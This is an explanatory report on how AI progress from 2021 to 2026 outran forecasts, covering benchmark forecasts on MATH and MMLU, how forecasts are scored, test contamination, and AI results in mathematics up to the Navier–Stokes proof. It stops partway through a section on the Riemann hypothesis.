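# Why AI progress outpaced expectations from 2021 to 2026, and the part machine learning played

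## What machine learning is and how a forecast of AI progress is scored

Machine learning is a way of building computer systems in which a training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers to fit data or earn rewards, so nobody has to write its rules by hand. Nearly all leading AI systems are built this way, and between 2021 and 2026 they passed many milestones years before most researchers and professional forecasters had predicted. For example, in an August 2021 contest, the research group of Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt asked paid forecasters to predict the best AI score by 30 June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters' central estimate was 12.7%, and the actual result was 50.3%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022).

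### Learning from examples

Suppose a bicycle courier wants to predict delivery times from distance, and past trips of 1, 2 and 3 km took 3, 5 and 10 minutes. The courier uses a program that predicts time by multiplying distance by some number w. Training starts from an arbitrary w, say 1, which gives predictions of 1, 2 and 3 minutes. These are off by 2, 3 and 7 minutes, and the squares of those misses add up to an error of 62. Calculus shows how steeply the error falls as w rises, and the program raises w in proportion to that steepness. With a suitable step size, the first step brings w to 2.16 and the error down to 13.6. The second brings w to 2.67 and the error to 4.2. After a few more steps, w settles near 3.07, where the error is about 1.9 and no further change in w lowers it. The program now predicts about 7.7 minutes for a trip of 2.5 km, a distance that wasn't among the examples.

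A spam filter can work the same way with more numbers. It can hold one number for each word, add up the numbers for the words in a message, and flag the message if the total is high. Training on mail that people have already sorted raises the number for "lottery" and lowers the number for "meeting".

Deep learning applies the same procedure on a larger scale to a neural network, which can have many billions of adjustable numbers, or "weights", arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, describes how early layers of an image-recognition network learn to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. No programmer specifies what an edge or a face is. Most leading models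 use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism lets the network focus on the parts of an input that matter most for interpreting the rest.

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. In pre-training, it learns from an immense amount of text, much of it from the internet, over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then train it further on chosen examples and on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

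In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and training adjusts it toward whatever scored higher. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one such method in unusual detail. The company gave a pre-trained language model problems in mathematics, coding and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and simple rules rewarded a correct final result and a required layout. The program then subtracted the average of the 16 rewards from each answer's reward and divided the result by their standard deviation. Leaving the layout aside, if a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and 4 of the 16 are correct, each correct answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training shifts the weights to make the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. When all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison,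 so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard for it.

At this stage nobody showed the model how to solve anything. Over 10,400 training steps its average score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, nevertheless rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer. (It did not start from nothing, of course: pre-training had already exposed it to a great deal of human writing.)

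Such training produces a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without this training answered "a sugar cube" and made up a justification for each line. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues, then answered with the coffee bean. Generating the extra reasoning text takes computing power every time someone uses the model. For most of the preceding decade, gains had come largely from bigger training runs, so longer reasoning gave developers another way to improve models.

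In symbolic AI, the older alternative to machine learning, people write the rules, logic and search procedures themselves. This approach dominated the field from the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s. MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, had about 450 rules and performed as well as some experts. But specialists had to supply the knowledge piece by piece, and such systems tended to fail on cases their developers had not foreseen. In practice, the two approaches overlap. People wrote DeepSeek's reward rules and the compiler that helped check the model's code, but the model's skill at solving problems came from training.

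### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MATH is one, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level, is another. Benchmarks are narrow, but they make forecasts easier to score. A forecast of 12.7% on MATH by a given date is much easier to mark right or wrong than a forecast that "AI will get much better at mathematics".

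Benchmarks eventually become saturated, meaning that the best systems score so high that the test can no longer distinguish them. Saturation differs from reaching human level, since models can pass the human score and still be far apart from one another. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's apparent ceiling. If the top models cluster at a low score, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a better method may separate them again.

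To measure this, they take the gap between the best and the fifth-best model and divide it by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. Call the result R. Their index is exp(−R²), which is near 0 when the leaders are well separated and 1 when they tie. Take a test with 10,000 questions on which the best model scores 92%. If the fifth-best scores 84%, the index is about 0.05. If the fifth-best scores 90%, it is about 0.78, above the 0.7 at which they call saturation high. (The formula deliberately treats 10,000 questions as if they were 100, to keep very large tests from dominating.)

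By this measure, 29 of 60 language benchmarks were highly saturated, including 43% of those less than two years old. The result is only precise enough to say "about half", because most benchmarks moved to a different saturation band when Akhtar and colleagues changed the formula's settings, although their ranking stayed much the same. The index also has no separate term for the ceiling, so a benchmark on which scores have only stagnated can get a high value too.

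Saturation matters for forecasting because it hides progress. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett's (2021) question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025, so even a large improvement after that could add only about five points. Researchers respond by writing harder tests, but those do not stay hard for long either. On Humanity's Last Exam, which its makers designed to be hard for AI, leading models gained 30 percentage points in a single year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

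A score can also overstate what a model can do if test questions leak into its training data, or understate it if faulty questions cause good answers to be marked wrong. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in all nine widely used benchmarks it examined.

### Scoring a forecast

A good numerical forecast is a probability distribution, which spreads 100% of the forecaster's belief over the possible results. The median is the value with half of the belief on either side. Once the result is known, its percentile is the share of belief the forecaster had placed at or below it. In July 2022 Steinhardt published personal forecasts for June 2023. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) that the MATH result landed at the 41st percentile and the MMLU result at the 66th. Steinhardt's median was therefore slightly high for MATH and somewhat low for MMLU, and both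 results were well within the expected range.

A result above the 95th percentile is in the far tail, which the forecaster gave no more than a 5% chance. Forecasters are "calibrated" if their stated probabilities match how often things happen, and a calibrated forecaster should see a result that high on about one question in 20. The 50.3% on MATH in 2022 was such a result. One miss proves little about a forecaster's calibration, and although several prove more, they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses, because a single strong language model can beat the forecasts for both mathematics and MMLU in the same month.

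A forecast for a yes-or-no question is a single probability. It is often scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1, no counts as 0, and a lower score is better. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Three years earlier, superforecasters (generalists with an unusually accurate record in past tournaments) had given that outcome a 2.3% probability and subject experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

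The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect the best (lowest) score when they report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 10% chance expects a score of 0.09 by reporting 10%, 0.10 by reporting 0%, and 0.13 by reporting 30%. Professional forecasters typically earn their fees under rules with this property.

A forecast's score also depends heavily on how the question defines its answer. The 50.3% result on MATH came out on 30 June 2022, the date the forecasts were for, and if it had come out a day later, the forecasts would have looked far more accurate. In 2023 a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3% on MATH, but readers of Steinhardt's post disagreed about whether it counted, because the original questions assumed that the AI had no calculator.

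### Three claims about speed

People often confuse three claims that need different support: that AI progress was fast, that it was faster than forecast, and that it was faster than the evidence at the time justified expecting.

We can show that progress was fast by comparing measurements, such as 6.9% on MATH in August 2021 and 94.8% by the start of 2025. To show that it beat expectations, we also need a written record of what people expected. Progress can be fast without beating expectations. The best MATH score rose from 50.3% to 69.6% in the year to June 2023, slightly less than Steinhardt's median forecast. On adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether image classifiers can cope with deliberately altered pictures, there was less progress than forecasters in the 2021 contest expected.

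Whether progress outran the evidence is much harder to establish, because it depends on what a careful person could have concluded at the time. The forecasters may have done a poor job. One reader of Steinhardt's 2022 post pointed to LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. That precedent was a reason to allow for a big jump on MATH, although the reader admitted to arguing with hindsight. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. The 50.3% reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that group's forecast for 2026. Since skilled people with time, money and a free choice of distribution also expected much slower progress, carelessness is an unlikely explanation, though all the forecasters could still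 have overlooked the same thing.

Comparing a forecast with a mechanical rule is fairer than judging it in hindsight. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 experts and superforecasters, individual participants failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute based this finding on 38 pooled questions, many of them about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events outside AI, where simple rules do well. The finding is therefore little evidence of whether a trend line would have predicted the jump on MATH.

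### The period and the forecasters

This report covers late 2021 to late 2026. The forecasts of mid-2021 are a good starting point because they gave full probability distributions for results on published tests, with deadlines each June from 2022 to 2025 and prize money for accuracy. They were also made more than a year before ChatGPT's release, so nobody could adjust them to fit the boom that followed.

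Machine learning researchers know the technology, but most have little practice at forecasting, and their casual opinions can differ from their written forecasts. In 2022 Steinhardt thought, partly from informal conversations, that the typical researcher was even more pessimistic about progress than the contest forecasters. A year later, the written forecasts that AI experts had made in the 2022 tournament looked better than those of the superforecasters. Steinhardt suggested that the effort of making a formal forecast had helped the experts, and that those willing to register one may be better forecasters to begin with.

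Superforecasters, by contrast, have a proven general forecasting record but often no background in AI. Across all the questions settled so far from the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, a useful baseline.

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly asks all three groups the same questions, in a survey introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In spring 2026 it asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters had been more sceptical than experts about AI benchmarks in 2022, so a group's relative caution can change.

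Company leaders' forecasts are the hardest to compare with the rest. Company leaders can see results long before outsiders do. One participant in the 2022 tournament, for example, did not answer the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public. Company leaders also have investors to persuade, and they tend to make their predictions in interviews and essays, often without a probability or an agreed test of whether the prediction was right.

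## Forecasts from 2021 and 2022 of how AI would do on exams

Steinhardt's group ran its August 2021 contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accurate probabilities. The contest covered four benchmarks: MATH, MMLU, adversarial CIFAR-10 and a video-recognition test called Something Something v2. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize fund, split across four yearly deadlines and some 60 to 70 participants, so the average payout was only about $20 per participant per question. The large errors were on MATH and MMLU, the two benchmarks made of exam questions written for people.

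### The two exams

MATH consists of problems from contests for the best American high-school mathematicians. Solvers have to produce an answer themselves, so guessing rarely helps. Here is an invented problem of the same kind: how many positive whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by 7 and leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5? The smallest is 21 and the rest follow at intervals of 35, ending with 966, so there are 28. A solver has to spot the pattern and do the arithmetic correctly.

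Steinhardt's group, which released the benchmark, tested it on computer science undergraduates, who scored between 40% and 90%. The best model of early 2021 scored about 7%, and accuracy rose very slowly as models got bigger. According to a 2023 review of these forecasts on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, the group concluded that if this continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as scale. Steinhardt recalled at least one person calling the dataset pointless because its problems were so far out of models' reach.

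MMLU's questions span 57 subjects, and many come from practice tests for university and professional exams. In an invented example, the test-taker must say what a country can no longer do if it fixes its exchange rate and lets money flow freely across its borders. The options are (A) set its own interest rates, (B) tax imports, (C) borrow abroad and (D) run a budget deficit, and the answer is A. Random guessing scores 25%, and most models did little better when MMLU came out in September 2020. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of that year, scored 44%. A team of experts, each answering in their own subject, would score about 90%.

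### What forecasters expected in 2021

The Hypermind forecasters expected progress on MATH to speed up each year. The best scores were well above their median every time.

| 30 June | Median forecast for MATH, made in August 2021 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| 2024 | 31% | at least 69.6% |
| 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% |

The last two scores are minimums, because a record cannot fall and the Metaculus question on MATH had already resolved at 94.8% in January 2025. AI came within two points of the forecasters' median for June 2025 three years before that date.

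Yet in August 2021 these forecasts had struck Steinhardt, who had expected MATH to stay hard for some time, as bold. Steinhardt called the prediction of more than 50% by 2025 "a big update" and found the idea of 80% by 2028 "wild".

Steinhardt's impression that most machine learning researchers expected even slower progress is hard to check, because Planned Obsolescence looked for advance predictions by other machine learning researchers and found none. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says the experiment showed that AI experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated progress. For the first year, however, only the paid forecasters had recorded numerical forecasts.

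The miss was smaller on MMLU. The median forecast for June 2022 was 57.1%, and the best score was 67.5%, by Chinchilla, a model DeepMind had published in March. This was also far out in the tail of the forecasters' distribution, but Hypermind's software may partly explain that, because it limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who had used the software, later guessed there was a 40% chance that a better interface would have brought the MMLU result inside Lifland's own 90% range. Lifland was about 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above the 95th percentile.

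### Steinhardt's forecasts for June 2023

In July 2022 Steinhardt spent an hour with the research group working out forecasts for the following June, and published the reasoning in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022). This lets us check the reasons as well as the numbers.

The 50.3% on MATH had come from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Minerva wrote out its working step by step, attempted each problem many times, and submitted its most common answer. Voting in this way alone added almost 17 points, because wrong attempts tend to produce different answers while correct ones agree.

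If scores on MATH had kept rising at their pace since March 2021, they would have reached about 85% by June 2023. But progress on other benchmarks had often slowed after a big first jump, so Steinhardt guessed that progress on MATH would slow to 60% of that pace, which gave a forecast of 71%.

The group also listed possible improvements. Choosing among the attempts by a better method than voting might add 8 points, and conceivably 25. More training on mathematics might add 5, better prompting for step-by-step work 3 to 5, and a better-trained underlying model about 4. Steinhardt's median guess was that a serious effort by a large company would add 21 points, which again gave 71%.

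Perhaps nobody would make that attempt. Steinhardt counted six record-setting language models published by laboratories since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is e^(−1.7), or 18%. For papers aimed at mathematics, at an estimated 1.1 a year, the chance is e^(−1.1), or 33%. If the two were independent, the chance of getting neither would be 6%. Steinhardt put the chance of no significant progress at 12%, partly because a year with few papers of one kind would probably have few of the other, and partly because a new model's developers might not test it on MATH.

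Steinhardt raised his median forecast from 71% to 73% because the Metaculus crowd forecast 74%. He gave an 80% chance of a score between 55% and 90%. The actual score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast.

It came from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a paper that describes training OpenAI's GPT-4 further on mathematics. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt attributed about 11 points of the gain to GPT-4 being larger, better trained and given more data than Minerva's underlying model, and another 8 to training it on its own correct step-by-step solutions. He estimated that it lost about 1 point because it was trained on less specialised mathematical text. These figures are guesses, since OpenAI had published little about how it built GPT-4. If they are roughly right, Steinhardt had foreseen most of the sources of improvement but forgot that newer models would be trained on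 more data as well as being larger.

Steinhardt's median forecast for MMLU was 82%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, at the 66th percentile of his forecast distribution. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were close to Steinhardt's on both exams and slightly more accurate.

Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH this time, but their median for MMLU in mid-July 2022 was only 72.5%. Published results already suggested a higher score. Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but Minerva was about 20 points better than Chinchilla on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the 57. A model that matched Minerva on those subjects and Chinchilla on the rest would score 67.5 + 20.1 × 19/57, or 74.2%. Steinhardt thought there was a 65% chance that someone would combine the two within the year, and pointed out publicly that 72.5% looked too low. Hypermind kept the question open for another month,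 but GPT-4's score of 86.4% was still far outside its forecasters' final range. Nobody could have known that score from public sources, but here the forecasters do seem to have neglected available evidence.

### The tournament of 2022

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, a different group of people forecast how AI would do on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with long passages. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the others were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and related subjects.

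Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups, and later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second round of debate and revised forecasts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. Many of the questions would take decades to settle, so the organisers could not award prizes on accuracy alone. They also paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023).

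Google announced Minerva around the time the first-round forecasts were due. In that round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, but Minerva scored 50.3% in 2022. By the final round, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts substantially, and the AI experts' median was 80%. One participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

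The news about Minerva probably changed these forecasts more than the debates did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion had not materially changed either side's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

The institute published its scoring of the first 38 settled questions in September 2025, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary:

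| Benchmark | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average of four, including the mathematical olympiad | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The olympiad question pulls both averages down. Without it they would be about 30% for the experts and 12% for the superforecasters.

Individually, the experts' results are not alarming, since events with a 21% probability happen about one time in five and 43.5% is close to even. Both groups erred in the same direction on every benchmark, but the superforecasters' forecasts were clearly worse.

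I would not make too much of the experts' lead, however.

There were few AI specialists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that on one of the tournament's questions about artificial general intelligence, only five of them answered, compared with roughly 30 superforecasters. Specialists were also more likely to have heard about Minerva before the first deadline, and they were an unusual sample. Readers of the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. People who expect AI to matter a great deal may have been more willing to stay.

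The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so general pessimism about technology does not explain their low AI forecasts. For 2024, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

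### The small number of questions

These results are few, and they overlap. The contest and the tournament both included MATH and MMLU, and the same language models raised the scores on both benchmarks.

A rough calculation shows how much the overlap matters. Suppose the percentages in the table are the chances each group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. If the three benchmarks were independent, all three results would fall in the top 20.1% of a calibrated forecaster's range, as they did for the superforecasters, only 0.8% of the time (0.201 cubed). If a single cause moved all three scores together, this could happen as often as 20% of the time. For the experts, the equivalent figures are 8% and 44%. The three results are therefore moderate evidence against the superforecasters' calibration and weak evidence against the experts'.

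The 2021 MATH forecast is stronger evidence because the forecasters had thought even a score above 20% extremely unlikely. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 20%, and the event happens, that single result shifts the odds by a factor of 20 in favour of the second forecaster's view.

Some evidence counts against the claim that people always underestimate AI. A commenter on *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* warned against reading too much into MATH and MMLU, and pointed to an earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus. That analysis, which Open Philanthropy dates to July 2021, covered a much larger sample of 64 resolved questions and found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected *more* progress than occurred. But all 64 questions had resolved before the jumps of 2022, and the commenter agreed that MATH and MMLU were more relevant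 than the average Metaculus question.

A later survey suggests that forecasters continued to underestimate AI after these exams. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, though, so 33% means five correct answers, and one more or fewer changes the score by almost seven points.

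### Test questions in the training data

Test questions can leak into a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. This is a real possibility for both exams, because contest problems and practice tests circulate online and developers train their models on web pages.

The contest rules addressed part of the problem by barring developers from training a model on MATH's test questions, or specifically on MMLU data. *Let's Verify Step by Step* also reported a MATH score about ten points higher than 69.6%, but Steinhardt did not count it because the method behind it had used forbidden data. Such rules cannot stop copies of the questions from getting into the training data unnoticed with the rest of the web.

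For leakage alone to explain why Minerva beat the 2021 forecast for MATH, the model would have to have memorized about 43% of the answers. This assumes it solved the other problems at the forecast rate of 12.7%, so that the memorized share m satisfies m + 0.127 × (1 − m) = 0.503. A model that reliably recalled 43% of the answers would score at least 43% with one attempt per problem, but Minerva scored only about 33% that way and reached 50.3% only with voting.

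Even if Minerva had memorized every answer it got right on a single attempt, it would still have solved about a quarter of the remaining problems by voting, twice the rate that forecasters expected. This calculation is not conclusive, because voting could also help a model with answers it has partly memorized. But Minerva's mistakes also look like those of a system that works answers out. Steinhardt estimated that around 30% of them were calculation errors, and accuracy was lower in harder topics such as intermediate algebra. Leaked questions may have added some points, but they are unlikely to account for most of the gap between the forecast and the result.

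The case is less clear for MMLU. By the same calculation, Chinchilla would have needed to memorize only about 24% of the answers to raise its score from the forecast 57.1% to 67.5%, and a multiple-choice score is weaker evidence of how a model reached its answers.

Contamination does not make the forecasts more accurate, because forecasters were asked to predict the best published score and could have allowed for leaks. It does affect how much ability we can infer from a high score, and new questions are a better guide to that. The International Mathematical Olympiad has new problems every year, and the tournament's forecasters were further off on it than on any other benchmark.

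## Mathematics, from contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis

AI beat written forecasts by more years in mathematics than in any other area. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey by the research group AI Impacts, and their median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in about 2054. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compares that estimate with the actual date, September 2026. The surprise built up over more than a year, starting with problems that already had known answers.

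### Olympiad gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems over two days, each worth seven points. Judges grade full written proofs, so a correct answer alone earns little. In July 2025 Gemini Deep Think, a Google DeepMind reasoning model that wrote its proofs in ordinary English, scored 35 out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The gold-medal threshold was also 35.

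In late 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about whether AI would improve smoothly or in sudden jumps, and they looked for a question on which their predictions would differ. Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of winning olympiad gold by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of gold at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve an olympiad's hardest problem by the end of 2025. No system did, because they all failed that year on problem 6, which is usually the hardest.

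Yudkowsky's forecast was the best of the four, though at 16% he still thought the result unlikely. The result shifts the odds in favour of his view by a factor of two over Christiano's and by a factor of seven over the superforecasters'. A factor of two is very little evidence about which of two people understands AI better.

Expectations about the olympiad then caught up with AI's progress. Planned Obsolescence (2026) graded predictions its author had made that January, including about an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad. In July, several systems scored a perfect 42.

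### FrontierMath

Olympiad problems require great ingenuity but only school mathematics. FrontierMath, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI released in late 2024, covers most branches of modern mathematics. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days, according to the question text of Mantic's *In what year will AI achieve 95% or higher score*. The problems were new and unpublished, so models were less likely to have seen them in training. A program marks the final answers, so a model needs the right result but not a proof.

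At first, the best models solved under 2% of the problems. OpenAI's o3 raised the record to 24% around the turn of the year. The record was 40.7% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Several groups had made forecasts. The earliest came from a survey by the website AI Digest of 421 people, most of them early in their careers in AI. Later in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute put the question to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Todd had joined that August.

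| Forecaster | Forecast | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents, about the start of 2025 | 40% at the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Todd, 2025 | 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Members of the public, 2025 | 50% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |

The oldest of these forecasts was the most accurate. Its respondents had the advantage of looking only one year ahead. They also expected fast progress in general, and half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. But that belief doesn't seem to explain their accuracy, since Epoch AI found that respondents who expected the milestone later did slightly better across the survey's benchmarks, though by a margin too small to mean much.

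Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel, but by the end of 2025 AI had already exceeded Todd's forecast for the end of 2026. Todd also forecast 97% for 2030, which AI nearly reached more than three years early. The panel's experts disagreed a good deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that 23% of them gave a median forecast of at least 90% for 2030, so a sizeable minority expected AI to saturate the benchmark, though not within a year or so.

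Every FrontierMath problem in these forecasts already had a known answer, which was one reason for caution. Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving such problems, however difficult, and having a new idea. The worry was reasonable, because a problem with a known solution can be solved with existing methods, whereas an open problem may need a method that nobody has invented.

Epoch AI also keeps a list of problems that nobody had solved when it posed them. By autumn 2026, AI alone had solved five of the 49 problems, and people working with AI had solved another five, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). The ten include one of the three problems that Epoch classes as potential breakthroughs and one of the six it classes as potential major advances. They also include finding a polynomial for the group M23. Every polynomial has a group that records how its roots can change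 places, and M23 was the only one of the 26 exceptional groups called "sporadic" for which mathematicians had not found a polynomial.

*Calabi-Yau at 50* concludes from scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier that AI can solve a typical, well-defined research problem 90% of the time. The list of open problems is a better test of that claim, and the success rate on it is about 20%, or 10% for AI alone. Those problems are harder than typical ones, since each had resisted at least some effort, so the true rate for research in general probably lies between these figures.

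### The first open problems

In May 2026 AI disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. It concerns how many pairs of dots can be exactly one centimetre apart when n dots are placed on a page. A row of dots gives n − 1 such pairs, a square grid gives nearly 2n, and a cleverly scaled grid gives slightly more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could give substantially more pairs than the scaled grid, but AI showed that some do.

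In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), one mathematician wrote that they would have recommended the AI disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals, "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard. The mathematician thought that if AI could find only proofs that need a few unexpected steps, this limit would last only if, for some fundamental reason, AI searched for such steps much less efficiently than people do. The mathematician bet that progress was not about to plateau and that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked, and was proved right in less than four months.

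Many less famous problems were also being solved with AI by then. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a review of papers that made substantial use of AI, found 717 mentions of named open problems. In 103 cases the problem remained open and in 93 it was only partly resolved, so the papers may have settled as many as 521. One that they settled was Joram Lindenstrauss's 1964 problem about retractions, which are maps that shrink a space onto part of itself. Only 92 of the 329 problems with a known date came from before 2000, and few people may have tried to solve the more recent ones.

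### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity changes over time. The fluid carries its own motion along with it, pressure pushes on it, viscosity (the internal friction that makes honey slow to pour) smooths out differences in speed, and an outside force such as gravity may also act on it. Engineers use the equations every day, but for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. The fluid's own motion can concentrate energy in a smaller and smaller region while viscosity spreads it out, and the question was whether the concentration can ever outpace the spreading.

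A simpler equation shows how a quantity can grow without limit in a finite time. If a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to itself, it becomes enormous but is finite at every moment. If it instead grows at a rate equal to its square, it equals 1/(1 − t) at time t, so it is 10 at time 0.9, 100 at time 0.99, and has no finite value at time 1. Mathematicians call this a singularity, or blow-up.

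The Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, with $1 million for each. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published an answer. Its proof shows that a fluid obeying the equations can reach a singularity in finite time, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI system produced the proof, using about 10,000 AI agents over 88 hours, as Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reported. (No real fluid reaches infinite speed. Long before that point, the equations stop being a good description of water or air, which consist of molecules.)

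OpenAI's blow-up needs a smooth outside force, which one of the official problem's accepted answers allows. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, made with extensive help from AI, that blow-up can occur without an outside force. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, list both versions among the year's prominent examples of problems mathematicians resolved with substantial help from AI.

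Credit for the September proof is in dispute. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

OpenAI released its proof both as a paper and in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof must spell out the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms or from something already proved. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the steps. People still have to confirm that the formal theorem has the intended meaning, but that takes far less work than checking the argument.

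### The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about prime numbers. Primes get rarer among larger numbers, and a smooth formula, the logarithmic integral, estimates how many there are up to any point. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and the formula overestimates this by 38,263. Mathematicians had checked many such cases but had not been able to prove that the error always stays small.

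Bernhard Riemann linked the error to a function that starts from the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, extended so that s can be a complex number. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers and at infinitely many other points. Riemann hypothesized that all those other points have real part 1/2. If so, the error in the prime count up to x is at most about √x × log(x) / (8π), apart from some small values of x. For x equal to one trillion, that limit is about 1.1 million, or roughly 0.003% of the count.

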